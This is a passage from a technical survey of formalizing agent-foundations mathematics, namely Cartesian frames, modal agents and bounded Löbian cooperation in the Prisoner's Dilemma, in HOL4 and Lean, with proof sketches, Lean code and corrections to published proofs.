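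Let M be D restricted to the rows that appear somewhere in Z. M is an additive subagent of D because it is D with rows deleted. Z uses every option of M, and combining Z with M gives the same frame as combining Z with D, so C is a multiplicative subagent of M. For Ann and Bob, M is the table with Take and Leave but not Check.

Conversely, additive and multiplicative subagents are both subagents, and a subagent of a subagent is a subagent. The printed proof omits this direction. It also treats C as *equal* to the combined frame, although the definition gives only equivalence. Both problems are easy to fix, but a formal proof would have to fix them.

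The subagent relation is not a partial order, which may surprise someone building a library. In Garrabrant's example, Alice can choose cake, choose pie, or let Bob pick. Alice is a subagent of the pair, who choose between cake and pie. If she commits to choosing for herself, Bob's preference no longer matters, and her table becomes equivalent to the pair's. Alice and the pair are therefore subagents of each other, although her original table is not equivalent to theirs.

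### What the formalization turned up

DeepMind's repository separates the general theorems from the examples, and its proof scripts depend on one fixed version of HOL4. Kumar does not appear to have published a line count or the hours he spent, so this case is little help in estimating how much work such projects take. His corrections in the comments extend to at least the eighth of the twelve posts.

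Separate example files are useful for testing whether a definition gives the results its author expected. In one example from the opening post, the environment has a single state and the agent can bring about any of four worlds. The agent can therefore prevent 15 subsets of W, all except W itself. The post lists only the five subsets with at most one world. A reader noticed the mistake, but evaluating the definition on the example would also have exposed it.

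The clearest correction from Kumar himself is in the comments on Garrabrant's *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors* (2020). A claim about replacing two frames with equivalent ones ended with the original frames instead of the replacements, although its proof established the intended result. Garrabrant fixed the claim and noted that the original version was trivial. A kernel would not have rejected that version, since it was true. Kumar found the error by comparing the statement with its proof, so the benefit came from the close reading that formalization requires.

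A proof checker would immediately catch other slips in the sequence. In the post on subagents, a commenter found a subagent symbol where there should have been an arrow, and two morphisms written in an order in which they can't be composed.

Most of the recorded corrections are of this kind, and no definition seems to have changed because of the formalization. The 2021 paper thanks Kumar among others for discussion and comments, yet it contains several errors that a formal version would rule out:

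- A footnote says that a certain pair of morphisms is bijective. The construction splits an agent's choice between two players, one of whom picks a group of options while the other picks, in advance, one option from each group. With Take and Leave in one group and Check alone in the other, there are 2 · 2 = 4 combinations but only three options. The two frames are equivalent, as the main text needs, because two of the four combinations both lead to Check.
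- The proof that two definitions of multiplicative subagent agree picks an arbitrary option of the larger agent. If that agent has no options, there is nothing to pick. The result is still true, but this case needs its own construction.
- One claim is that moving the same choice into the environment twice has the same effect as doing it once. As defined in the paper, the operation uses a way of grouping the agent's current options. After the first move the agent has different options, so the old grouping doesn't apply to them and the second move is undefined. The posts also have a version that groups worlds instead, which avoids the problem.

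None of these undermines the theory, but they suggest that formalizing a body of work does not correct the prose version unless someone compares the two.

A larger doubt is how much the proofs needed checking. Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter presents Cartesian frames as a paradigm for thinking about agency, and readers should not expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network. Shah skipped most of the proofs and could still reconstruct convincing arguments for many of the theorems. He left the general definition of a subagent out of his summary because he found it too unintuitive. Formal examples would probably help more with a definition like that than formal proofs would with the easy theorems.

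### Frames in a typed logic

In higher-order logic every object has a type, and a set contains objects of a single type. Types can't be empty, but the theory needs frames in which the agent has no options. So a formalization in HOL4 has to represent the options as a set within some type, because a set can be empty.

That creates a problem with functions, which in HOL4 are defined on a whole type. Two functions that agree on every option may differ on objects that aren't options, and HOL4 then counts them as different. Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that a frame with no options and one state has exactly one morphism to any other frame. With ordinary HOL4 functions there could be many such morphisms, so the definition of a morphism must also fix the values outside the relevant sets.

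Kumar's hardest problem was size. One operation in the theory builds a third frame from two others, and the new frame's options are the morphisms between them. Suppose all options must come from one infinite type, so that the collection of all frames can be a set. If there is only one world, every pair of functions is a morphism. By Cantor's theorem, there are more functions from an infinite type to itself than elements in the type, so the morphisms cannot all be encoded as elements of it.

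Kumar considered restricting the theory to finite frames, where one can write each function as a finite list and code it as, for instance, a string. He asked Garrabrant whether this would lose much. Garrabrant thought it wouldn't, since he had mostly been imagining finite cases, but added that a later extension to probabilistic strategies might need infinite ones. The 2021 paper allows frames of any size, so a finite formalization would not cover all of it.

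Definitions that begin "there is a frame such that" cause a related problem. The definition of a subagent in terms of Z doesn't restrict what the columns of Z can be, but HOL4 rejects a definition that mentions a type not determined by the types of its arguments. Garrabrant gives an equivalent definition that avoids Z: C is a subagent of D if, for every state e of C's environment, some morphism (g, h) from C to D and some state f of D's environment satisfy h(f) = e. This definition quantifies only over morphisms and states of the two given frames.

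Lean handles size differently. Its types come in levels, and the collection of all frames at one level is a type at the next level up. The morphisms between two frames stay at the frames' own level, so infinite frames cause no trouble. Here are the definitions and a proof that a subagent of a subagent is a subagent:

```lean
universe u

structure CartesianFrame (W : Type u) where
  Agent : Type u
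  Env   : Type u
  eval  : Agent → Env → W

structure Morphism {W : Type u} (C D : CartesianFrame W) where
  g   : C.Agent → D.Agent
  h   : D.Env → C.Env
  adj : ∀ a f, C.eval a (h f) = D.eval (g a) f

def Subagent {W : Type u} (C D : CartesianFrame W) : Prop :=
  ∀ e : C.Env, ∃ (m : Morphism C D) (f : D.Env), m.h f = e

theorem Subagent.trans {W : Type u} {C D K : CartesianFrame W}
    (h₁ : Subagent C D) (h₂ : Subagent D K) : Subagent C K := by
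  intro e
  obtain ⟨m, f, rfl⟩ := h₁ e
  obtain ⟨n, k, rfl⟩ := h₂ f
  exact ⟨⟨n.g ∘ m.g, m.h ∘ n.h,
    fun a x => (m.adj a (n.h x)).trans (n.adj (m.g a) x)⟩, k, rfl⟩
```

The code does not use Mathlib. Lean allows empty types, so frames without options need no special treatment, and a function from an empty type is automatically unique.

### Old proofs and a moving prover

HOL4 was a natural choice for Kumar because he already knew it well. He was the first author of *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, which grew out of a 2014 conference paper and used HOL4 to prove the soundness of higher-order logic. An author can finish a small project much faster in a familiar prover.

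Fixing the version of HOL4 lets anyone who can still build that version check the proofs, however HOL4 has changed since. The disadvantage is that the old files may not work with newer ones. According to HOL4's release notes, the April 2024 release changed the kernel to support a faster tool for computation, and the developers renamed the release series to mark the change. HOL4's repository data show that work on the prover continued into 2026. A proof script may fail under a newer version merely because a tactic behaves differently or a lemma has a new name, and someone then has to repair it even though the mathematics hasn't changed.

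Moving the proofs to another system is harder. OpenTheory is a project for sharing proofs among HOL4, HOL Light and ProofPower, which all use higher-order logic. Recent libraries for agent foundations are in Lean, which uses a different logic, so they cannot simply import Kumar's theorems.

No later formal development appears to build on his files, though people have used the theory. More than fifty posts and comments link to Garrabrant's introduction, including posts on finite factored sets, generalised models and the boundaries between agents, but none of the titles suggests a formal proof. One reader encoded the opening example in Avalog, an experimental theorem prover, but did not take it much further.

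Formalizing Cartesian frames in Lean today would probably be easier from scratch than by translating the HOL4 scripts line by line. The definitions, the equivalence of the different notions of subagent and the decomposition theorem would probably take a few hundred lines. Kumar's statements would still be a useful guide, since he has already worked out which side conditions they need. A Lean author could drop the restriction to finite frames and the associated coding of functions, which existed only because of HOL4's logic.

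## Modal agents: cooperation by proof without length limits

Of the five candidates, only Cartesian frames and modal agents appear to have been formalized already. Modal agents are programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, after each has read the other's source code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the game in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Each player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

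When players can read each other's source code, a player's choice of program can affect the opponent's action. An early program, later named CliqueBot, cooperates exactly when its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate and nobody can exploit them, but they defect against a version of themselves with one harmless difference in the code. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

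Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that look for proofs about each other instead.

### Four agents

Here □A means "Peano arithmetic (PA) proves A", and [X(Y)] means "X cooperates with Y". The symbol ⊤ stands for a true statement and ⊥ for a contradiction, so ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. PA+1 is PA with ¬□⊥ as an extra axiom.

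| Agent | Cooperates with X exactly when | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CooperateBot (CB) | always | ⊤ |
| DefectBot (DB) | never | ⊥ |
| FairBot (FB) | PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot | □[X(FB)] |
| PrudentBot (PB) | PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot | □[X(PB)] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬[X(DB)]) |

PrudentBot's formula can express provability in PA+1 with the same box it uses for PA, because PA+1 proves a statement exactly when PA proves that ¬□⊥ implies it.

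If everything PA proves is true, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates unless PA proves that the opponent will cooperate. Assuming only that the theory is consistent would not be enough. PA with the added false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent theory, but a FairBot that used it would cooperate with a program that cooperates if PA is inconsistent and defects otherwise. Since PA is consistent, that program would defect and exploit FairBot.

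Two FairBots are also in equilibrium, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out to show. A player who switches to a program that defects against FairBot gets 0, because FairBot defects in return. A player who switches to one that cooperates gets at most 2. Neither switch improves on the 2 that each player gets when two FairBots cooperate, but this argument doesn't establish whether they do cooperate.

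### Why two FairBots cooperate

Mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation, since each program waits for a proof about the other. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. By their definitions, PA proves □B → A and □A → B. The rest takes three steps:

1. A proof of A ∧ B yields a proof of each part, so PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
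2. Combining this with the definitions gives □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
3. Löb's theorem turns the implication in step 2 into a proof of A ∧ B.

The two programs can have different code and use different programming languages. They can even use different theories, provided that both theories prove everything PA proves.

Barasz and colleagues label the formula in step 1 a tautology. It is obvious, but it isn't a tautology of propositional logic, because □ is not a propositional connective. A tactic that proves only tautologies would fail on it, and a formal proof has to use two facts about □ that logicians call derivability conditions. There are three in all:

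- If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- PA proves □A → □□A.

Löb's theorem follows from the three conditions and the diagonal lemma, the standard device for self-reference in arithmetic. Suppose PA proves □P → P. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence S such that PA proves S ↔ (□S → P).

1. PA proves S → (□S → P), so by the first two conditions it proves □S → (□□S → □P).
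2. By the third condition PA proves □S → □□S, so it proves □S → □P.
3. With the assumption □P → P, this gives □S → P.
4. S is equivalent to □S → P, so PA proves S, and by the first condition it proves □S.
5. Steps 3 and 4 give P.

If P is ⊥, the theorem is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a theory that proves its own consistency, □⊥ → ⊥, also proves ⊥.

The argument leads to cooperation only because FairBot looks for proofs of cooperation. Two agents that each cooperate *unless* they find a proof that the other defects will defect against each other, by the same three steps with defection in place of cooperation.

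### Why PrudentBot needs a stronger theory

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, so FairBot gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and illustrate it with the common cold. A sick person would rather stay home than infect others. But the virus could have mutated into something worse and didn't, so a person who cooperated as FairBot does would go out and spread it to return the favour, which is absurd. Like the virus, much of the world behaves in ways that don't depend on predictions of our behaviour.

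PrudentBot avoids the mistake by checking that its opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the check. FairBot passes it, but the proof requires more than PA. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly when PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, which is to say when PA proves a contradiction:

[FB(DB)] ↔ □⊥.

"FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to the consistency of PA. By Gödel's theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom. Duclaux and colleagues explain that, more generally, if the opponent searches for proofs, PrudentBot has to establish that a search fails, which PA cannot prove without assuming its own consistency.

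### Outcomes as a finite calculation

Although PA has infinitely many proofs, Gödel–Löb provability logic (GL) lets us work out what these agents do in a few lines of calculation. GL treats □ as a symbol with its own rules. It adds two axioms to propositional logic, □(A → B) → (□A → □B) and □(□A → A) → □A, and the rule that □A is a theorem whenever A is. The second axiom is Löb's theorem in symbols.

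A modal agent acts according to a formula in which every reference to the opponent's actions lies inside a box. The formula may also mention what the opponent does against simpler modal agents, as PrudentBot's mentions DefectBot. The formulas of two modal agents form a system of equations, and a fixed-point theorem for GL guarantees that the system has a solution, unique up to provable equivalence. This guarantee depends on the boxes. Without them, two agents that each copied the other's action would give A ↔ B, which has two solutions. If one agent instead did the opposite of the other, there would be no solution.

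One can find the solution using a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The formula □A is true at a world if A is true at every lower world. World 0 has no worlds below it, so every formula □A is true there, even □⊥. At higher worlds □⊥ is false. Each agent's action at a world depends only on lower worlds, so one can work out the actions in order, starting at world 0.

For two FairBots, A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. Both A and B are true at world 0. They are therefore true at world 1, and the same reasoning applies at every higher world, so the FairBots cooperate.

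PrudentBot against FairBot needs more columns:

| World | □⊥ | FairBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot's second condition, inside the box | PrudentBot against FairBot | FairBot against PrudentBot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | true | C | true | C | C |
| 1 | false | D | true | C | C |
| 2 | false | D | true | C | C |

The fourth column is ¬□⊥ → ¬[FB(DB)]. It is true at world 0 because ¬□⊥ is false there, and true at higher worlds because FairBot defects against DefectBot. Rows 1 and 2 match, so all later rows are the same, and both agents cooperate.

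A weakened PrudentBot checks its second condition in PA, so the formula inside the box is just ¬[FB(DB)], which is false at world 0. It therefore defects against FairBot from world 1 on, and FairBot defects against it from world 2 on. The same change also stops it from cooperating with itself.

The calculation always ends. As one moves up the chain, a boxed formula can change only once, from true to false, and the values of the boxed formulas at one world determine their values at the next. Once these values are the same at two neighbouring worlds, they stay the same at all later ones. With k boxed formulas in the system, the values settle by world k. The settled values determine what the agents do, assuming PA is sound.

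The world at which an action settles also has a meaning. PA+2 is PA+1 with its own consistency as a further axiom, and so on upwards. PA+n proves what an agent does exactly when the action is the same at world n and all higher worlds:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FairBot's action | C from 0 | D from 1 | C from 0 | C from 0 |
| PrudentBot's action | D from 2 | D from 1 | C from 0 | C from 0 |

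PA alone proves every instance of cooperation here. Proving that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot takes PA+2, as Barasz and colleagues also find.

### Theorems about all modal agents

A modal agent that cooperates mutually with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot must check how its opponent acts towards some other agent, as PrudentBot does with DefectBot. Suppose that X's action depends only on how its opponent acts towards X, so that its action against any opponent Z is φ([Z(X)]). Against CooperateBot this is φ(⊤). If X and FairBot cooperate with each other, then PA proves [X(FB)], because FairBot has found a proof of it. PA then proves □[X(FB)], which is the condition for FairBot to cooperate. So [FB(X)] is equivalent to ⊤, and X's action against FairBot is also φ(⊤). Since X cooperates with FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

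Barasz and colleagues also prove that modal agents respond only to behaviour. If PA proves that two programs act alike against every opponent, a modal agent treats them alike. CliqueBot can treat two such programs differently, so it isn't a modal agent.

No modal agent is best against every opponent. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with agents that PA proves to cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against FairBot and PrudentBot, which both defect against DefectBot. A less contrived obstacle is WaitFairBot, a family of agents with one member for each number K. WaitFairBot cooperates with X if PA+K is consistent and proves that X cooperates with WaitFairBot. The consistency condition is true, so it never changes what WaitFairBot does, but it makes WaitFairBot's cooperation hard to prove. Barasz and colleagues claim that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve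 mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough.

They left out the proof because it had grown too long, and gave an outline in a footnote. The outline fails at its last step, which is to show that X defects against WaitFairBot for every sufficiently large K. For a counterexample, let X cooperate unless PA proves that its opponent defects against CooperateBot. X defects against DefectBot, as required. But WaitFairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so PA has no proof that it defects, and X cooperates with WaitFairBot for every K. Proving that X does so requires PA+(K+2), which is stronger than the theory WaitFairBot uses, so WaitFairBot defects and exploits X.

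The claim about *mutual* cooperation is still true and has a short proof on the chain. WaitFairBot defects against everyone at worlds 0 to K, because its consistency condition is false there. X's action at a world depends only on lower worlds, so up to world K it acts against WaitFairBot as it would against DefectBot. If K is large enough, X has settled on defection by world K. Above world K, WaitFairBot cooperates only if X cooperated at every lower world from K on. X defected at world K, so WaitFairBot never cooperates with X.

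Anyone who tried to follow the footnote's argument in a proof assistant would have gotten stuck at the false step. Proof agents make this kind of check easy, and results whose proofs are missing from the literature are probably better targets than the cooperation of two FairBots, which many people have checked by hand.

### Formalizing the outcomes

One possible target is the calculation itself. A statement becomes a function from worlds to truth values, and the following Lean code, which doesn't use Mathlib, proves that two FairBots cooperate:

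```lean
def Box (A : Nat → Prop) : Nat → Prop :=
  fun n => ∀ m, m < n → A m

theorem loeb (A : Nat → Prop) (h : ∀ n, Box A n → A n) (n : Nat) :
    A n := by
  induction n using Nat.strongRecOn with
  | _ n ih => exact h n ih

theorem fairbots_cooperate (A B : Nat → Prop)
    (hA : ∀ n, A n ↔ Box B n) (hB : ∀ n, B n ↔ Box A n) (n : Nat) :
    A n ∧ B n :=
  loeb (fun k => A k ∧ B k) (fun k h =>
    ⟨(hA k).2 fun m hm => (h m hm).2,
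     (hB k).2 fun m hm => (h m hm).1⟩) n
```

On the chain, Löb's theorem is ordinary induction. If A is true at a world whenever it is true at all lower worlds, then it is true everywhere. The fixed-point theorem is just as easy, because the equations define each world's values by recursion from those at lower worlds. All four agents, the table of outcomes and the theorem about WaitFairBot would probably fit in a few hundred lines.

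In 2014, two of the paper's authors wrote a program that computes the outcomes. This is a weaker check than a Lean version, which would come with a proof, because readers have to trust the program, but the difference is small for outcomes this simple.

Full GL, whose variables stand for arbitrary statements, also needs models that branch like trees, because a formula with variables can hold on every chain and still not be a theorem. GL is decidable nonetheless. Marco Maggesi and Cosimo Perini Brogi formalized its completeness (every formula true in all its finite models is a theorem) in HOL Light, along with a decision procedure that returns, for each formula, either a HOL Light theorem or a model in which the formula fails. HOLMS, a HOL Light library for modal logics, extends this work to other systems. Bilotta, Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2025) point out that the standard method proves completeness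 for many modal logics in a uniform way but fails for GL, which needs a separate argument. Someone who only wants to know what two modal agents do can skip that argument and use the chain.

### Formalizing the link to arithmetic

In the Lean theorem above, `Box` is a rule about numbered worlds rather than a statement about proofs, and the kernel cannot check the interpretation of `A` as "the first FairBot cooperates". Justifying that interpretation requires defining PA's formulas and proofs, coding them as numbers, writing "PA proves A" as a formula of arithmetic, and proving the derivability conditions. The third condition, □A → □□A, is usually the most laborious to prove because it requires carrying out part of the coding inside PA itself.

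Each agent then becomes a formula with one free variable, which is replaced by the opponent's code number. FairBot refers to its own code, so constructing it requires the diagonal lemma. PrudentBot's formula relies on the fact that a statement is provable in PA+1 exactly when PA proves it from PA+1's extra axiom, and PA must prove this equivalence too.

The last piece is arithmetical soundness, the result that every theorem of GL becomes a theorem of PA when one replaces its variables with sentences of arithmetic. One also needs the fact that GL proves every variable-free formula that is true at all worlds of the chain. Robert Solovay proved the much harder converse of arithmetical soundness, that GL captures every such principle about provability in PA. A pilot can leave out his result because no outcome depends on it.

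The choice of provability formula is part of the trusted base, and a mistake there would be easy to miss. Suppose someone formalizes "PA proves A" as "there is a proof of A, and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬A". If PA is consistent, this is true of exactly the same sentences as the ordinary definition. Yet PA can prove that no contradiction is provable in this modified sense, because it has a particular proof of ¬⊥ and can check that no smaller number codes a proof of ⊥. If Löb's theorem held for the modified definition, PA would then prove ⊥. So if PA is consistent, the theorem fails for this definition, and the argument for FairBot's cooperation fails with it. A formalization therefore needs to show that its provability formula satisfies the derivability conditions, as well as that it is true of the right sentences.

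Lean users no longer have to build all this themselves. Foundation is a Lean 4 library for mathematical logic, which Duclaux and colleagues consider the most advanced of its kind. Its entry in Lean's package index, Reservoir's *Foundation*, lists Gödel's first and second incompleteness theorems among the main results, along with modal logic and provability logic. The usual proof of the second theorem uses the coding, diagonal lemma and derivability conditions described above. The same group has a separate package for provability logics, FormalizedFormalLogic's *ProvabilityLogic*. It was at version 0.1.0 in July 2026, so its definitions will probably change.

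A formalization built on Foundation would mostly need to add the parts specific to modal agents, which are their definition by levels, the substitution of one program's code into another, and the theorem that their actions in PA satisfy the equations in GL. This would probably take hundreds or a few thousand lines of new code. Without Foundation, the prerequisites would also have to be formalized, and they would be many times larger than the theory that uses them.

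### Berns's library

A. M. Berns has already done at least part of this work in *Formalized Agent Foundations*, a Lean 4 library released in 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Duclaux and colleagues cite its ModalAgents part as the closest earlier work to their own, and describe it as a mechanization of the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues with unbounded provability. The library's title suggests a wider scope, but they discuss only this part. They don't report its length, which theorems are finished, or how much effort it took to write, so their account gives no basis for estimating the effort the next candidate would take.

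Anyone who wants to build on the library should first check how it defines the box. If the box is an operator of GL, the theorems establish outcomes that a short program could compute, and the link to arithmetic is still missing. If it is PA's provability formula, the library contains the half that takes more work, and others could reuse it for any theory in which agents reason about proofs. They should then run `#print axioms` on the main theorems to see, for instance, whether the library introduces the derivability conditions as axioms. That would be a reasonable shortcut for studying agents, but it would leave out most of the arithmetic.

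Duclaux and colleagues add that ModalAgents has no evaluator, meaning no definition of how a program runs. This matches the 2014 theory, in which agents are formulas. FairBot could not run as an ordinary program anyway, because against DefectBot it would search for a proof forever and never defect.

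## Agents with limited proof search: a short argument that took 159,000 lines

An obvious fix for FairBot's endless search is to limit it to proofs of at most k symbols. Two such programs still cooperate if k is large enough, though one might expect each to search for a proof about the other until it ran out of strings to check, and then defect. The argument takes about a page, but one of its assumptions took 96,000 lines of Lean to prove.

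### DupocBot and CupodBot

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, define two programs that mirror each other:

- DupocBot(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation", cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it. Otherwise it defects.
- CupodBot(k), for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects against it. Otherwise it cooperates.

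Both programs always halt, but what they do can depend on k. DefectBot's defection is easy to prove, but not in ten characters, so CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot and gets exploited. With a limit of a billion characters, CupodBot finds a proof and defects.

If the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot, like FairBot, is safe from exploitation, and CupodBot never exploits anyone. For large k, two DupocBots cooperate with each other and two CupodBots defect, even though CupodBot looks like the friendlier program. Critch and his co-authors asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DupocBots would do, and around 95% expected them to defect.

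### Löb's theorem with a budget

Let □ₖA mean that A has a proof of at most k symbols, and let p(k) be the statement that DupocBot(k) cooperates with a copy of itself. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, DupocBot(k) finds it and cooperates, so □ₖp(k) → p(k). Löb's theorem does not apply directly, because it requires this implication for proofs of any length.

*Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version that does apply. If a proof system S proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k, then S also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

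The proof follows the usual one but also tracks proof lengths. It uses a smaller budget g(k) that grows faster than log k and much more slowly than k. The diagonal lemma gives a statement ψ(k) that S proves equivalent to □_{g(k)}ψ(k) → p(k).

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Then S can prove that it has one. This second proof may be longer, so allow it E(g(k)) symbols.
2. By the definition of ψ(k), the two proofs combine into a proof of p(k). Its length is about g(k) + E(g(k)) plus a multiple of log k, which pays for writing out the number k.
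3. For large k this total is below k. So □ₖp(k) holds, and p(k) follows.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that □_{g(k)}ψ(k) implies p(k), which is equivalent to ψ(k). S therefore proves ψ(k) for all large k at once, with a single proof of fixed length.
5. Substituting a particular k into that proof adds only a multiple of log k symbols. For large k the result fits within g(k), so □_{g(k)}ψ(k) holds, and steps 1 to 3 give p(k).

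The 2022 paper assumes that S can express every computable function, write the number k in about log k symbols, use abbreviations, and verify a proof of length ℓ with an internal proof whose length is proportional to ℓ. Step 1 depends on the last assumption, which makes E linear. Critch's original theorem allows E to grow faster. He says linear growth is a reasonable expectation for real theorem provers because most checking consists of comparing strings. Neither paper proves linear growth for a specific system.

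The 2022 restatement also contains a slip. It allows budgets f(k) other than k, but requires only that f(k) eventually exceed *some* constant multiple of log k. The 2016 theorem, with linear E, requires f(k) to eventually exceed *every* constant multiple. The lemma is false under the weaker condition. For a counterexample, let f(k) be a tenth of the number of binary digits in k, and let p(k) be the statement k ≠ k. If a proof is always at least as long as its conclusion, no proof of p(k) can fit within f(k), and S can prove this. S then proves that □_{f(k)}p(k) implies p(k), because the premise is false, so by the lemma S would also prove k ≠ k. The slip is harmless because the paper only uses budgets of k and k/2, but Lean would not have accepted the lemma.

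### The first Lean version

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, which Levine credits to Duclaux and colleagues, appeared at a 2026 workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. It contains nine programs and hand-written Lean proofs of what happens in each of the 45 pairings, including each program against itself. An automated pipeline reproved 40 of the 45 results. The pipeline takes a strategy described in ordinary language and produces verified theorems about its outcomes.

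How impressive that is depends on what the library assumed. If it took Critch's conditions on the proof system as given, most outcomes would follow in a few steps. Deriving those conditions from the axioms of arithmetic would be far harder. The abstract doesn't specify a proof system. But in September 2026 Levine cited the formalization and still listed as an open problem proving, for one specific system and coding, a condition that Critch's theorem needs, so the first version probably assumed that condition.

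### A proof system fixed in every detail

In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues published a second version that does specify the system. Their S is Peano arithmetic with two extra constants, c_C and c_D, which stand for the two actions. An added axiom makes one of them 0 and the other 1 without fixing which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, with numbers written in binary.

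The code builds on Foundation, the Lean library for mathematical logic, and adds ten definitions that a reader has to trust. Three define the language and axioms of S, the length of a proof, and □ₖ. Another three set how numbers code programs and how sentences refer to programs and formulas. Three more turn a program's search into a precise sentence, and the last defines what a program plays. One file restates all ten, so a reader can check what the results mean without reading the rest of the code.

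The rest is long. The formalization has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, with no `sorry` and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. The researchers designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure, and proof agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models wrote most of the code. The work took about two months, with commits on 23 days:

| Step | Days with commits | Lines | Result |
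| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S and conditional Löb | 4 | 23,000 | definition of S; bounded Löb's theorem and DupocBot's cooperation with itself, both assuming bounded inner necessitation |
| Bounded inner necessitation | 5 | 96,000 | proof of that assumption |
| Outcome matrix | 8 | 20,000 | results for twelve programs against each other |
| Partial transparency | 2 | 14,000 | programs that know their opponent only in part |
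| Reading guide and audit | 5 | 6,000 | reorganization, check of axioms, removal of unused code |

(The days add up to 24, presumably because one day had commits in two of the steps.)

Step 1 of Critch's proof uses bounded inner necessitation, which takes up 60% of the code. It is the bounded counterpart of the derivability condition □A → □□A. If A has a proof of at most ℓ symbols, then S must be able to prove, within some limit P(ℓ), that such a proof exists. S must also be able to prove that this always works. A paper can justify this by remarking that proofs are easy to check, but a formal version has to construct the internal proofs and count their symbols.

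Duclaux and colleagues proved that a polynomial limit of degree 16 is enough, but they did not obtain the linear limit that the 2022 paper assumes. The argument for cooperation still works because step 1 only concerns proofs of g(k) symbols, and g(k) can be a small power of log k. Any fixed power of log k is eventually smaller than k.

The budget k may have to be very large before the theorem applies. If one ignores all constants, (log₂ k)¹⁶ drops below k only when k reaches about 3 × 10³². The true threshold for two DupocBots may be far lower, but the formalization proves only that one exists. Levine's open problem includes finding an explicit value, and that part is still open. Knowing the value would let someone plan for a large enough budget. Even with a high limit, the search can be short. As Critch and his co-authors point out, the proof doesn't depend on the order in which a program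 tries candidate proofs, so two DupocBots that try the right one first will cooperate almost at once.

Line counts are a poor measure of the human effort here. The agents produced the 96,000 lines over five days of commits, while the outcome matrix, with about a fifth as much code, took eight days. Duclaux and colleagues don't report what the agents cost. At the Poincaré project's price of just under a cent per line, the whole formalization would cost about $1,400, excluding salaries.

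The order of the work is a useful model for smaller projects. After the first four days, the team had a version of bounded Löb's theorem that explicitly assumed inner necessitation. Outcomes proved from that version would have held for any proof system that satisfies the assumption. The next 96,000 lines showed that S is such a system. This part of the project most clearly needed a computer, as it is hard to imagine anyone writing or checking it by hand.

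### Exchanging the two actions

Critch and his co-authors left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot with the same large k, but they conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. For the unlimited versions of the two programs, a short calculation on the chain of worlds gives the same answer. DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects at world 0, and they do the opposite at every later world. This calculation ignores proof lengths, so it doesn't settle the limited case.

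Critch and colleagues considered and rejected another approach, based on symmetry. Each program is the other with C and D exchanged, but exchanging the letters in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker that both programs use, so the symmetry is imperfect.

Duclaux and colleagues removed the obstacle by building the symmetry into S. Because the axioms don't determine which of c_C and c_D is 0, exchanging the two constants throughout a proof gives another valid proof with the same number of symbols. The outcome then follows from a short argument:

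1. Suppose DupocBot finds a proof of at most k symbols that CupodBot cooperates with it.
2. Exchanging the actions turns this into an equally long proof that DupocBot defects against CupodBot.
3. But DupocBot cooperates, since it found the first proof. S would have proved a false statement, which is impossible. So DupocBot finds no proof, and it defects.
4. CupodBot finds no proof either. A proof that DupocBot defects would turn, by the same exchange, into the proof that DupocBot failed to find. So CupodBot cooperates.

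This holds for every k, however small. It uses neither Löb's theorem nor inner necessitation, so it does not depend on the 96,000 lines.

The second step is delicate because S can mention a program only through a term for its code number. If that term were an ordinary numeral, exchanging c_C and c_D would leave it unchanged, and the new proof would still be about the original programs in their original roles. Duclaux and colleagues therefore construct names that contain the two constants, so that the exchange turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's. The same has to work for formulas that a program mentions inside a □. A reader of an informal proof could easily miss this difficulty, which is essentially the one Critch and colleagues had noticed.

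The theorem is about S, which its designers made symmetric. In a system that fixed C as 0 and D as 1, the exchange would not in general turn proofs into proofs of the same length, so the argument would fail. The conjecture may well be true in such a system too, but it would need a different proof.

### DIMCID always defects

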